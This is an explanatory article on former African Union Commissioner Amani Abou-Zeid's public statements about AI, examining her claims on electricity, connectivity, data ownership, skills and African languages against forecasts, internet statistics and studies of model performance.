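# Amani Abou-Zeid's public statements on AI, the digital divide and African agency

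## Who is Amani Abou-Zeid, and what is the record of her statements on AI?

Amani Abou-Zeid is an Egyptian engineer and development official who served from 2017 to 2025 as Commissioner for Infrastructure and Energy of the African Union (AU), an organisation of 55 African states. Her department prepared the Continental Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy, which the AU adopted in July 2024. From late 2023 until she left office, she spoke about AI at ministerial meetings and international summits. She argued that AI matters to Africa, that African countries need electricity, connectivity, their own data and trained people to benefit from it, and that they should have a say in the rules for AI.

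### Office and career

A commissioner heads a department of the AU Commission, the union's executive and secretariat. The Commission drafts policies and the member states decide on them. Even an adopted policy such as the AI strategy is not binding. It takes effect in a country only when the government turns it into national law or policy, which the AU calls domestication. So when Abou-Zeid said that Africa "must" do something about AI, she spoke for a body that could draft, coordinate and persuade but could not compel a government to act.

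The World Bank's *An interview with Dr. Amani Abou-Zeid*, from January 2021, lists energy, transport, tourism and information and communications technology (ICT) in her portfolio. By October 2024 the AU was also calling her Commissioner for Infrastructure, Energy and Digitalisation. Her department therefore handled power lines, data networks and AI policy, which may help explain why she so often spoke of them together.

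The World Bank describes Abou-Zeid as a trained telecommunications engineer. According to the FIA Foundation's biography, *H.E. Dr Amani Abou-Zeid*, her first degree is a BSc in electrical engineering from Cairo University. She also has an MBA in project management from Université Senghor, a master's in public administration from Harvard, a PhD in social and economic development from the University of Manchester and a diploma in arts from the Sorbonne. Before joining the Commission, she spent more than 30 years at the African Development Bank, the UN Development Programme and USAID, mostly on infrastructure and energy programmes. She came to AI as an infrastructure official, and neither biography mentions any research or technical work on AI.

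She won a second term in 2021. By early April 2025, Lerato Mataboge held the post, the Ethiopian News Agency reported in *African Union Champions AI for Africa's Socioeconomic Transformation* (2025). No statement by Abou-Zeid on AI since she left office has been found.

### The Continental AI Strategy

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) traces its origins to a 2019 meeting of African communications ministers in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt. The ministers asked member states to set up a working group to study a common African position on AI, a framework for training and a think tank. The AU's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, later gathered AI experts in Addis Ababa to finish a draft, apparently in August 2023, according to its *Pioneering Africa's AI Future*. In November 2023 ministers approved a "conceptual framework" setting out the main elements.

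The strategy then went from framework to adoption in eight months. The Executive Council, made up of member states' ministers, endorsed the framework and told the Commission to speed up. The Commission held online consultations in April 2024 and had a draft ready in May. Communications ministers endorsed the strategy in June, and the Executive Council adopted it in Accra, Ghana, at its session of 18–19 July.

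The African Union (AU) Commission thanked UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, for technical and financial support in the *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), but only for technical support in the final version. This outside help matters because the strategy is presented as Africa-centric, though most of the listed contributors are officials from AU bodies, African regional organisations and member states.

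The strategy has five focus areas:

- harnessing the benefits of AI, especially in agriculture, education, health care, public services, climate change, and peace and security
- addressing its risks, including those to human rights, gender equality, safety and the integrity of information
- building capabilities, which covers energy, broadband, computing power, data centres, datasets, skills and research
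- fostering regional and international cooperation
- stimulating public and private investment

These include fifteen action areas, from national governance systems to partnerships with the rest of the world. The Commission assigned itself several tasks, including writing a five-year implementation plan, running African-led research on the risks and hosting an annual conference on AI safety and security. Most of the work is left to member states, which are to write national AI strategies, train and keep specialists and find domestic funding, and to companies and foreign donors, which are to invest. The executive summary doesn't include a budget.

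Abou-Zeid signed the one-page foreword, her most formal statement on AI. In it she went through the same five areas and wrote that Africa was "laying the necessary foundations to become an integral participant in the AI revolution". She closed by urging countries "to accelerate the domestication of the strategy", which her office had no power to require.

Abou-Zeid directed the work on the strategy and became its public face, but there is no sign that she drafted the text. The acknowledgements credit her "leadership and guidance", name Souhila Amazouz, a senior policy officer, as overseeing the coordination of the technical team, and thank several dozen contributors. Her biography for an energy conference, CERAWeek's *H.E. Dr. Amani Abou-Zeid*, credits her with launching an AI strategy for Africa.

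### The statements, and her basic case

Her main statements on digital technology and AI are these:

- January 2021: the World Bank interview, on digital policy in general.
- November 2023, apparently: a call for investment in digital infrastructure and skills before a meeting of AU ministers, which the Chinese state broadcaster's African service reported in CGTN Africa's *AU official calls for additional investments in Africa's digital technology*.
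- June 2024: a speech opening the online session at which communications ministers endorsed the AI strategy.
- July 2024: the signed foreword.
- August 2024: a speech in her name at a meeting on national AI policies in Addis Ababa.
- October 2024: remarks at the World Health Summit in Berlin.
- February 2025: remarks at the AI Action Summit in Paris, shortly before she left office.

AI appears late in this record of Abou-Zeid's statements. In the World Bank interview she talked about broadband, regulation, investment and cyberattacks during the pandemic but never mentioned AI, although the ministers had requested a working group more than a year earlier. In the later CGTN Africa report, she talked mostly about mobile money, e-commerce and e-learning, and the need to design them around African users. The only remark about AI attributed to her there is that the draft strategy aimed to put Africa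 at the forefront of its ethical and inclusive use. From June 2024 on, she spoke mainly about AI.

"Contrary to popular belief, AI is highly relevant for Africa," Abou-Zeid said in Berlin, according to the African Union. Her reason was that young Africans are "tech-savvy and eager to embrace digital transformation", and investment in AI would give them tools for innovation and growth. She also pointed to health and infrastructure projects in Zambia, Morocco, Zimbabwe, Rwanda and Egypt, and added that it would not be enough for only a few countries to adopt AI.

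The Addis Ababa speech cited a 270% rise in AI-related searches in Africa over a year, as reported by Google, and a finding, attributed to Stanford University's AI Index for 2024, that 27% of Kenyans used ChatGPT daily. These figures are limited evidence of uptake, because searches measure curiosity as much as use, a large percentage rise can start from a small base, and Kenya is one country out of 55. They do count against the view that Africans have no interest in AI.

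A sceptic could find some grounds for doubting her claim of AI's relevance in the strategy her own department produced. It includes a 2021 European Union comparison in which Africa's contribution to AI remained small beside that of the United States, China, the EU, the United Kingdom and India. It also says plainly that "Evidence on the social and economic impact of AI on Africa is lacking." Neither point refutes her, since a country can gain from a technology it does little to develop. But her claim was largely about what AI could do after investment, and the strategy contains little measurement of what it had already done.

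### Her words and the press office's

Apart from the foreword and the interview, most of the record comes from AU press releases, which mix sentences in quotation marks, paraphrases of what she said, and background written by the Commission's communications staff. Only the phrases in quotation marks can be attributed to her, and even then with some care.

The speech of August 2024 is the clearest case. In a release of 28 August, the African Union (2024) quoted Abou-Zeid at length, with tags such as "noted H.E. Dr. Amani Abou-Zeid" and "concluded Commissioner Abou-Zeid". Yet the same release states that she was "represented by" Waleed Hamdi, head of the Information Society Division in her department, who delivered the speech. Nardos Bekele-Thomas, head of the AU's development agency, spoke at what seems to have been the same meeting. In the prepared text, in *AI for Good in Africa*, Bekele-Thomas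 (2024) greets Abou-Zeid among the guests. That greeting is weak evidence that Abou-Zeid attended, because it was written in advance and the release is explicit that Hamdi represented her. The speech is good evidence of the position she put her name to, but poor evidence of how she would have phrased it.

Something similar appears in a speech that the AU reported her giving in person. The African Union's June release, *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024), quotes her describing AI as bringing "tremendous opportunities" and as a "driving force" for positive change, economic growth and social progress. The introduction to the strategy has "enormous opportunities", followed by nearly the same sentence about a driving force. Either she was reading from text her department had prepared or the press office was working from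 it. This is ordinary practice for a senior official, and it means her quoted statements often record the department's agreed line. Although the release's headline uses the word "adopt", the ministers had only endorsed the strategy and passed it on, and it was adopted a month later.

### The forecasts around her words

Her statements appear alongside two figures, $15.7 trillion for the world economy and $1.5 trillion for Africa, both by 2030. Neither figure appears in a direct quotation from her.

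The world figure comes from *Sizing the prize*, a 2017 report by the accounting and consulting firm PwC. PwC's economists modelled AI's effect on world output and found that it could raise output in 2030 by up to 14%, or $15.7 trillion in 2016 prices. Of this, $6.6 trillion would come from higher productivity and $9.1 trillion from consumers buying better and more personalised products. PwC warned that the results showed the size of the potential gain and were not direct estimates of future growth. CGTN Africa wrongly attributed the gain to the AU's draft framework for the AI strategy, which it said "is projected to contribute" the $15.7 trillion.

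The African figure is harder to defend. *Africa at the Forefront of AI Revolution* (2025), the African Union's release on the Paris summit, opens with a forecast that AI could add as much as $1.5 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030, which it equates with 6% of GDP. The press office wrote that sentence, repeating a line from the strategy, where the AU credits the figure to the same PwC study. But PwC's regional chart has no separate figure for Africa. It gives $1.2 trillion, or 5.6% of GDP, for "Africa, Oceania and other Asian markets" combined, so the AU's number for Africa is larger than PwC's number for a region that includes it. PwC also expected developing countries to gain less than others because they would adopt AI more slowly.

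The claim's two figures are also inconsistent with each other. If $1.5 trillion is 6% of GDP, then GDP is $25 trillion. The African Development Bank forecasts a $1 trillion gain by 2035, as reported in WeeTracker's *AI Boom On Track To Supply USD 1 T GDP Boost* (2025). That gain equals nearly a third of Africa's current annual output, so current output is a little over $3 trillion. Africa's economy would have to grow about eightfold by 2030 for the AU's sentence to be true. 6% of today's output is a little under $200 billion.

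The German software company SAP (2025) later gave the same $1.5 trillion figure, but on the condition that Africa captured 10% of the global AI market. Ten per cent of PwC's $15.7 trillion world total is $1.57 trillion, so somebody probably calculated the figure this way and others repeated the result without the condition. That would be a poor calculation, because the $15.7 trillion is a rise in world output, not the size of a market. The August 2024 speech in Abou-Zeid's name put the global AI market at $255.8 billion by 2033, a tenth of which is about $26 billion.

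Others besides the AU have misused the PwC study. The Nigerian newspaper Leadership reported that a Microsoft Africa director told journalists AI could bring the continent $1.2 trillion, a 5.6% increase in its GDP. PwC gave those figures for a larger region that includes Africa. The strategy itself contains a more cautious estimate of $110 billion to $220 billion a year. It starts with a forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey of what generative AI might add to the world economy each year, and takes 5% of that as Africa's share. The 5% is only an assumption, but the result is at least a plausible size for a $3 trillion economy.

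Newer forecasts still disagree. PwC estimated in 2025 that AI could add up to 4.9 percentage points to African GDP by 2035, according to *AI adoption to enable African businesses to unlock growth* (Malinga, 2025). The African Development Bank's $1 trillion figure for the same year is several times larger, unless Africa's economy grows enormously by then.

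## Why does she say that electricity and connectivity must come before AI?

Abou-Zeid argues that people reach most AI services over the internet, which depends on powered masts, cables and phones, and that many Africans lack dependable electricity. A connection also does little for someone who cannot afford it or has never learned to use it. She had made most of this argument about digital services in general by 2020, and she applied it to AI in 2024.

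The evidence supports Abou-Zeid if her claim is that poor infrastructure limits how many Africans can use AI. It doesn't support a strict order in which infrastructure must be built before AI can be adopted, and she usually doesn't claim that.

### The chain

She made an early version of this argument in May 2020, in a keynote to the Estonian e-Governance Academy's online conference. According to the African Union's *AU Commissioner Abou-Zeid calls for solidarity and partnership* (2020), she said that most of Africa was still unconnected, or had slow connections at unaffordable prices. She added that connections were unreliable most of the time because "energy is not reliable all the time". She also listed poor coverage in rural areas and landlocked countries, a lack of skills "especially among girls and women", and "non-natural languages", by which she probably meant languages that are not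 the users' own. Landlocked countries have a particular problem because their traffic has to cross a neighbour's territory to reach undersea cables.

Mobile networks need electricity to run their masts, and people need somewhere to charge their phones. A mast without steady grid power needs batteries or a diesel generator, which makes the service more expensive.

In the World Bank interview of January 2021, she said that nearly 300 million Africans, about a fifth of the population, lived more than 50 kilometres from a fibre or cable broadband connection. Operators can still serve such areas by carrying mobile traffic over microwave or satellite, but this usually means less capacity at a higher price. When asked for the biggest challenge, she began with coordination, regulation and investment, then mentioned the distance from cables as an additional one.

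In October 2024, at a session on AI in health that Google organised in Berlin, Abou-Zeid said, "Without reliable power, the promise of AI cannot be fully realised." The African Union press office added, in its own words, that investment in energy was as critical as investment in technology.

Abou-Zeid also used the word "fully" in 2021, when she called the lack of high-speed internet a hurdle to Africa's efforts to "fully harness" digital transformation, and again in Paris in 2025. She said that AI would do less without electricity, which is a weaker claim than calling electricity a strict precondition. The weaker claim is easier to defend. It also changes the policy advice, since it allows governments to build power lines and introduce AI at the same time.

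### Checking two of her numbers

The press office also reported from Berlin that 75% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable access to electricity. It gave no source, year or definition of "reliable", so the figure is best treated as her claim, not an established statistic. The definition matters because a clinic with no supply and a clinic with a few power cuts a week could both count as unreliable. During a cut, a nurse at the second clinic could still use a chatbot on a charged phone, but an X-ray machine with AI software to read the images would stop.

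In the 2021 interview she also cited a target in the AU's digital transformation strategy for an additional 300 million people in Africa to come online by 2025. This target can be checked against the number of people who actually came online.

The main source of internet statistics is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) reports that 36% of people in Africa use the internet. But ITU's Africa region is smaller than the African Union's, because ITU counts Egypt, Abou-Zeid's own country, among the Arab States, along with the rest of North Africa and a few countries further south such as Sudan and Somalia. In the Arab States, 70% of people use the internet. Subtracting a 2020 figure for ITU's Africa region from a 2025 figure for the whole continent would therefore count millions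 of North Africans as new users when they might have been online for years.

There is no matching 2020 figure, but we can work backwards to calculate how many people must have been online that year if the target had been met. The table uses rounded UN population estimates. Its figure for the whole continent assumes that the Arab States' 70% also applies to the African countries in that group.

| | ITU's Africa region | Whole continent |
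|---|---|---|
| Population in 2025 | 1.25 billion | 1.55 billion |
| Online in 2025 | 450 million | 660 million |
| Online in 2020, if the target was met | 150 million | 360 million |
| Growth needed each year | 25% | 13% |

Both required growth rates look too high to have been met. According to ITU's *Statistics* page, the share of the world's population online rose from 60% in 2020 to 74% in 2025. That added 1.3 billion users, or about 5% a year. ITU (2025) put growth in the least developed countries at 7.4% in 2025, faster than in most other groups. So Africa almost certainly missed the target on ITU's definition, which required the number of users to triple in five years. It probably missed the target on the AU's definition too, though that result depends on a rougher estimate.

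Maktar Sek, an official at the UN Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA), described a similarly slow pace at an AU forum in June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #43 African Union Open Forum Advancing Digital Governance and Transformation* (2025). He said connectivity had risen from 37% at the end of 2023 to 38% a year later, which he called "not acceptable". In a region with the same population and growth rate as ITU's, that rise would mean a little over 20 million new users a year, while the target needed 60 million.

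Sek's 38% for 2024 is higher than ITU's 36% for 2025, but this does not mean that internet use in Africa fell, because ITU revises its estimates. ITU (2026), for example, revised the previous year's world total. ITU's figure for low-income countries rose from 23% in the 2025 edition to 32% in the 2026 edition, as reported by Wang (2026) in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*. Such a large jump in one year probably reflects revised data or a changed list of countries more than new users.

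### Coverage is no longer the main obstacle

Much of her early argument was about rural areas without a signal and people far from a cable. That part is now out of date. At the Internet Governance Forum in Addis Ababa in November 2022, Antonio Pedro, then acting head of UNECA, said that 70% of Africans technically had access to mobile internet but fewer than 25% used it, according to captions published by the Internet Governance Forum (2022). Four years later, the mobile operators' trade body, the GSMA, put coverage at 92% and use at 28%, according to Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa*. The two may not have measured quite the same thing, but coverage clearly grew more than use, by about 22 percentage points compared with about three.

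The GSMA's 28% is lower than ITU's 36% partly because the GSMA counts only people who use mobile internet on their own devices. ITU counts anyone who has gone online from any device in the past three months, as Our World in Data's *Share of individuals using the internet* (2026) explains. That definition is broad for judging who can use AI, since it includes someone who borrowed a phone once in that period.

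The GSMA blamed the gap partly on the cost of handsets and a lack of digital skills. Wang reported that only 57% of people aged ten and over in low-income countries worldwide have a mobile phone. So of the obstacles Abou-Zeid listed in 2020, prices and skills now explain the gap better than a lack of rural coverage. Government spending on more masts won't help people who already live within range of one but can't afford a phone. Some remedies need no construction. Sek argued that governments tax the telecommunications sector badly, and that better-designed taxes would increase broadband use and, eventually, revenue.

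At the same forum, Jacqueline Jijide, a digital inclusion practitioner from Malawi, asked for projects that begin with what a rural community needs. Digital Watch summarised this as a challenge to "infrastructure-first approaches", with connectivity supplied as part of solving a particular local problem. This is a fair criticism of any plan that builds a network and assumes people will use it, but Jijide's projects would still need electricity and a connection. The same summary gives a figure of approximately 700 million Africans without electricity, with no source.

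### What the Kenyan figures show

The August 2024 speech in Abou-Zeid's name cited a figure of 27% of Kenyans using ChatGPT daily. This counts against the claim that infrastructure must come first, because if that were true, there should be little AI use in countries where most people are offline.

The Kenyan figure of 27% for daily ChatGPT use is wrong as stated. It comes from a survey of just over 1,000 people in each of 21 countries, which University of Toronto researchers ran in October and November 2023 and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* republished. In Kenya, 81% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT, and the 27% is a share of that group, which makes it about 22% of the sample. The true figure may be lower, because *New SRI/PEARL survey now published, reveals worldwide public opinion about AI*, from the Schwartz Reisman Institute, which ran the survey, gives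 the matching worldwide frequencies as shares of ChatGPT users, a smaller group than people who have heard of it. South Africa was the only other African country in the survey, and its daily figure was 13%.

Two other surveys also give reason to doubt that the sample represented Kenya's population. In a nationally representative telephone survey by GeoPoll, only 32% of Kenyans were aware of AI. In Pew Research Center's *AI awareness around the world* (2025), Kenya and India were the only two of 25 countries where fewer than half of adults had heard even a little about AI. Yet both countries had the highest awareness of ChatGPT in the Toronto survey. Different questions could explain part of this discrepancy, but the most likely explanation is that the Toronto researchers reached mostly educated, connected people in both countries.

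Newer figures have the same limitation, though it is stated more openly. Talk Africa reported that 97.5% of online adults in Kenya used AI tools at least monthly in a 2026 survey, the highest rate of any country covered. The rate was 71.5% in the United States and 62.8% in the United Kingdom, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya tops global AI usage rankings*. The threshold for counting as a user may be low, since the report's worldwide estimate of AI users includes people using tools built into Microsoft Office. Still, Kenyans who are online don't lag behind Americans in using AI. But Talk Africa quoted a senior Kenyan official, Stephen Isaboke, as saying that 60% of people within range of a network remain offline. If he is right, even near-universal use among the rest reaches only about four in ten people within range.

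Kenya's experience therefore suggests that AI can spread before everyone has electricity and connectivity, but that gaps in access limit how many people can use it. AI spread quickly there among people who already had power, a phone and data. Poor infrastructure is also not the only reason people do not use AI. Restless Development's *Work, Study & Leisure in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on 1,864 responses from young people in more than 65 countries, lists ethics and personal choice as reasons alongside technical barriers.

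One argument for putting infrastructure first still holds. If AI spreads only among the connected, its benefits go to people and countries that are already ahead. Lerato Mataboge, who succeeded Abou-Zeid as commissioner, said in May 2025 that Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt had received over 83% of African AI start-up funding in the first quarter of that year. "AI should help narrow the digital divide, not widen it," she said, according to *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa's Prosperity and Collaboration*, published by PIDA, the AU's infrastructure programme. The risk of widening the divide is a stronger reason to speed up access to electricity and cheap phones than to hold back AI where people can already use it.

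### Compute joins the list

In Paris in February 2025, Abou-Zeid said that Africa must invest in infrastructure "from high-performance computing to skilled AI talent", the African Union reported. She had not mentioned the processing power needed to train and run AI systems in her 2020 keynote or the 2021 interview, but it was not new to her department. The African Union release of August 2024 had listed computing among the AI strategy's priorities.

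Unlike electricity and connectivity, local compute is not needed to use AI. A student in Lusaka can use a chatbot that runs in a data centre on another continent. Local compute matters to people who want to build AI, such as a laboratory training a model for an African language, though even they can rent machines abroad if they have the money and accept depending on foreign providers. When Abou-Zeid added high-performance computing to these requirements, she was asking for Africa to produce AI as well as use it.

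Her successors make much the same case. At a meeting in Addis Ababa in May 2025, Mataboge named four gaps: digital infrastructure, AI skills, good datasets and funding. Selma Malika Haddadi, the AU Commission's deputy chairperson, called for data centres running on renewable power, regional compute hubs and cross-border networks. PIDA put Africa's share of the world's AI compute at 1%, though the continent has nearly a fifth of the world's people. According to the African Union, the closing communiqué committed participants to developing infrastructure, datasets and compute. These reported remarks still include electricity, but for data centres rather than clinics.

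An African declaration on AI from April 2025 envisages a $60 billion fund for infrastructure, companies and research, according to CIPESA (2025), an African technology policy organisation. The fund is an aspiration, and would be about 17 times the size of the continent's whole data-centre market in 2024. Qubit Hub's *Insights from the Africa AI Village at UNGA 80* estimates that market at $3.49 billion in 2024, rising to $6.8 billion by 2030.

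Haddadi and Qubit Hub both favour regional hubs because sharing would make the problem smaller. A hub needs steady power at one site and good cables to its neighbours. A government could arrange that years before it brings reliable electricity to every rural clinic, so it could end up with a well-powered data centre while most of the country's clinics still have power cuts.

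## What does she mean by African ownership of data, and which skills does she call for?

Abou-Zeid said, "In the age of customisation, Africa must produce and own its data," at the session on AI in health that Google organised at the World Health Summit in Berlin in October 2024. According to the African Union, she had just complained that existing AI models are based on data that "does not represent African populations", which leads to biases "in health and other sectors".

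She didn't explain in Berlin what owning data would involve. The policy her department had produced suggests that she meant African countries setting the rules for their data and sharing in the benefits, more than keeping all of it in Africa. She wanted Africans to build AI products as well as use them, but she was vague about which skills they should learn.

Her remarks in Berlin combined two separate claims, one about whether data represents Africans and one about who owns it. Representative data would make AI work better for Africans regardless of who held it, and a dataset owned by an African government could still leave out half the country's people.

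### How unrepresentative data lead to errors

A diagnostic model learns from examples, such as X-rays that doctors have labelled with the correct disease. Training adjusts the model's internal settings so that its answers match the labels as often as possible. If few of the examples come from one group of patients, errors on that group barely affect the overall score, so training does little to correct them. If the developers test the model on patients from the same hospitals, they won't notice the problem. *Between the hype and harm*, a review of research on AI and health in sub-Saharan Africa, also traces bias to data collection, training and validation (testing).

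Datasets can leave out diseases as well as groups of people. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) tested a model trained on skin-cancer images. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each category, fell from 0.62 to 0.21 on unfamiliar conditions. The gap between skin tones for the same disease was only 0.10 to 0.18, and it didn't consistently favour light or dark skin. A hospital seeking a better model for African patients might therefore gain more from photographs of locally common diseases than from a wider range of skin tones in a cancer dataset.

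There is a shortage of African-language text for training chatbots. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* that African languages make up less than 0.5% of FineWeb2, a large collection of non-English web pages used to train models, while Russian alone makes up 13.3%. The three models they compared had lower average scores on African languages than on those of any other region. They hypothesize that the lack of training text is part of the reason.

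Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, looked at what happens when people ask for medical advice in an African language. They wrote 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, and put them to six models in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. In one question, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop treatment. The right answer is no, because the standard course lasts six months and stopping early encourages drug resistance. Two fluent Hausa speakers separately graded the 128 answers against Nigeria's national treatment guidelines. A correct answer scored 2, a partial one 1, a wrong or unintelligible one 0 and an actively harmful one −1. The average scores were:

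| | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Five small models that can run without the internet | 1.57 | −0.03 |
| One large commercial model | 2.00 | 1.75 |

The small models gave harmful answers to 5% of the English questions and 25% to 38% of the Hausa ones, depending on how the researchers counted unintelligible replies. One model often answered in Swahili, which is unrelated to Hausa. Two of the small models had extra medical training, but in Hausa they did no better than general models of similar size.

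This small test only partly supports Abou-Zeid. It compared languages, not groups of patients, and it didn't show that a lack of training data caused the errors. The large model, which the researchers accessed through Google's Gemini service, also did well in Hausa although it isn't African-owned.

*HealMed* (2026), a larger test, had a similar result. A team that included 23 physicians and other medical experts tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages. On multiple-choice and reasoning questions, average accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower in Swahili than in English, and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. But the five proprietary models scored only 1.9 to 5.5 points lower across Thai, Swahili and Zulu than across the six languages with the most digital text.

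Abou-Zeid's complaint about "existing AI models" is now too broad when it comes to language. It applies much more to small and openly available models than to the best commercial ones. But small models still matter because they can run in clinics without a reliable internet connection.

### What "own" could mean

Suppose a hospital in Ghana has a collection of chest X-rays, and a foreign company wants to train a diagnostic model on them. African ownership of the X-rays could mean several things:

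- The patients have rights over their own images, including the right to refuse.
- The Ghanaian government decides who may use the images and for what.
- The images stay on servers in Ghana, or at least in Africa.
- Ghana or the patients get a share of what the company earns.

A country could have any one of these without the others. The government could sell access against the patients' wishes, for example, or an American company could run the servers in Accra.

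Abou-Zeid's fullest statement on the subject is her signed foreword to the African Union's *AU Data Policy Framework* (2022). She wanted to raise citizens' awareness of privacy, build infrastructure to host and process data, ensure "equitable access and sharing of benefits", and "preserve states' sovereignty and ownership", and she named only states as owners. CIPESA's *Five Takeaways From the 2022 African Union Data Policy Framework Brief* points out that the framework doesn't bind member states.

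In the body of the Framework, the African Union does more for individuals by recommending independent data protection authorities and legal rights that give people effective control of their personal data. It also suggests exploring data trusts, in which an independent trustee manages data for a group of people and has a legal duty to act in their interest. A trustee could negotiate with the company on behalf of all the Ghanaian patients, who lack the bargaining power to do so individually.

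It matters whether the state or the individual owns the data, because a government may want it for purposes its citizens would reject. *Data was never free*, an argument for digital sovereignty by the Nairobi research institute ACTS, acknowledges the criticism that sovereignty claims can shield governments from their own citizens. But ACTS is more concerned with money, and complains that nothing goes back to a Kenyan farmer whose cropping patterns help train a global AI model, or to a Ghanaian patient whose data contribute to a drug that Ghana can't afford.

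The Framework proposes to recover some of this money mainly through tax. In it, the African Union argues that a country is entitled to tax the profits that global platforms make from its residents, but that current international rules give African countries no basis for doing so. Several governments have instead tried to get money from foreign platforms by taxing mobile money or the use of apps such as WhatsApp and Facebook. African users bore the cost of these taxes, which made digital services more expensive and slowed their spread.

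### Can Africa own its data and let them flow freely?

In Paris in February 2025, Abou-Zeid called for "an environment where data flows freely, while respecting privacy and security", the African Union reported. This is largely compatible with African ownership of data, since African countries can set rules for data and still exchange it. Her 2022 foreword had already combined states' ownership with "the free and secure flow of data across the continent".

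In the foreword, however, she was writing about data moving between African countries to create a single digital market. In Paris she didn't limit this to Africa, and the quoted sentence doesn't mention ownership. Privacy and security rules wouldn't stop a foreign company from taking anonymous crop data, training a model on it and paying nothing. If she meant that data should flow freely to anywhere in the world, she was giving up much of what ACTS wants from ownership, but one sentence in a press release isn't enough to tell whether she meant that.

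The Framework describes three ways to regulate transfers of personal data abroad. The United States allows most transfers with few prior checks, the European Union allows them once certain safeguards are in place, and China and Russia require government approval and often local storage. Abou-Zeid's two statements fit the European approach best. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The African Union's Data Policy Framework* also concludes that the AU generally supports data sovereignty but discourages broad data localisation laws, which require data to stay in the country.

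The case for localisation is strongest for sensitive records. African Business' *Building AI on African terms* (2026) accepts it as a legitimate safeguard for government, security, health and electoral data, and adds that it can encourage investment in local data centres. Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya have released draft AI policies that describe dependence on US technology companies as a threat to security and sovereignty, according to iAfrica.

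Cost and security are among the arguments against storing all data at home. The African Union warns in the Framework that some countries lack the data centres to do this, and that making local companies keep duplicate copies is expensive. Keeping the only copy in one country can also expose it to cyberattacks and foreign surveillance. Security depends more on encryption, access controls and good laws than on where the server is.

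Storing data in Africa doesn't guarantee that Africans control it. African Business notes that a few foreign companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Huawei, dominate cloud services in Africa, and that Huawei has used the demand for sovereignty to sell more of its data centres there.

Strict localisation could worsen the bias that Abou-Zeid complained about. A model that represents African patients needs records from many countries, and a small country may have too few cases of a disease to train a model by itself. If all 55 AU members kept their health data within their borders, researchers would struggle to combine the data. They could train a shared model without moving the records, but that would need compatible systems and rules in each country.

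A reasonable compromise is to keep the most sensitive data at home and let the rest move under agreed conditions. African panellists recommended sorting data this way, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #14 Data Without Borders?*, and the AU recommends it in the Framework. The Panafrican News Agency reported in *AU begins talks on cross-border continental data sharing regulations* that experts were still reviewing draft rules on data categories, sharing and cross-border flows years after ministers endorsed the Framework.

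### The skills she calls for

The African Union paraphrased Abou-Zeid as saying in June 2024 that Africa needed a strong pool of talent and more public-private partnerships to promote homegrown digital products. She wanted the continent to be an innovator and producer in the digital economy as well as a consumer. In the 2022 foreword, she wrote that developing "human and institutional capacity" would help young Africans take part in that economy, and in Paris she included skilled AI workers in the infrastructure Africa needed.

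These are broad aims, with no targets for how many people should learn which skills. In 2020 she singled out girls and women as lacking digital skills, but she doesn't mention them in her quoted remarks on AI from June 2024, Berlin or Paris.

She was a little more specific in her Berlin speech, where she said it was essential "to produce and interpret data" that reflect African populations. That takes people who can collect and label medical records and check a model's answers against local patients. She also wanted to eliminate "automation biases". The term usually refers to people's tendency to trust a machine over their own judgement, which better data won't fix. Health workers also need training to question a model's answers, such as a nurse who gets a fluent but wrong answer in Hausa.

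*Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026), a study of Kenya, criticises the "skills fix", the belief that training people will solve both unemployment and dependence on foreign technology. Jili argues that if foreign companies still own the platforms and control the data, training mostly prepares Africans for the industry's lower-paid jobs. For example, African Business reports that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour labelling toxic content for the developers of major AI systems. These workers produced data, but Abou-Zeid is unlikely to have meant this kind of work when she spoke of Africa becoming a producer.

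African start-ups offer better examples. They are building legal, financial, health and education tools on top of ChatGPT and DeepSeek at fairly low cost. These products are homegrown in that Africans design and sell them, but foreign companies provide the underlying models and can raise their prices or change their terms. Jili is right that training alone won't change who owns the technology, but a country with no trained people couldn't do much with ownership either. This is therefore a reason to add to Abou-Zeid's demands while keeping the one about skills.

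### Languages and heritage

Abou-Zeid told ministers in June 2024 that "AI systems should be able to reflect our diversity, languages, culture, history", according to the African Union. She linked this to creating a competitive African AI market. In Paris she called the preservation of heritage, languages, cultures and traditions "a crucial ethical issue".

A model can handle a language well and still do badly on questions about its speakers' culture. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) tested models on questions about African culture. Openly available models scored considerably worse on these than on general-knowledge questions, even when both were in English, so language wasn't the only obstacle. Their scores also fell when the questions were in African languages, while those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model, fell very little.

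The amount of text available also varies widely among African languages. Azime and colleagues found that Egyptian Arabic has the most Wikipedia articles of any African language and Moroccan Arabic the most documents in FineWeb2, with Afrikaans second in both. Most of the continent's more than 2,000 languages have much less text than these three.

Preserving heritage can also conflict with making AI reflect it. Developers need texts or recordings to teach a model a language or an oral tradition, and a community might prefer to keep some of these to itself. If states own the data, as the 2022 foreword implies, a government could hand them over anyway. In her quoted remarks, Abou-Zeid doesn't say who should decide.

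### The agreement with Google

On 17 February 2026, a year after Abou-Zeid's Paris speech, her successor Lerato Mataboge signed a memorandum of understanding with Google for the AU Commission. The African Union (2026) announced it as a partnership to advance "Africa's Sovereign AI". Its five priorities are:

- AI, digital and cloud infrastructure
- skills
- research and education
- start-ups
- policy and governance

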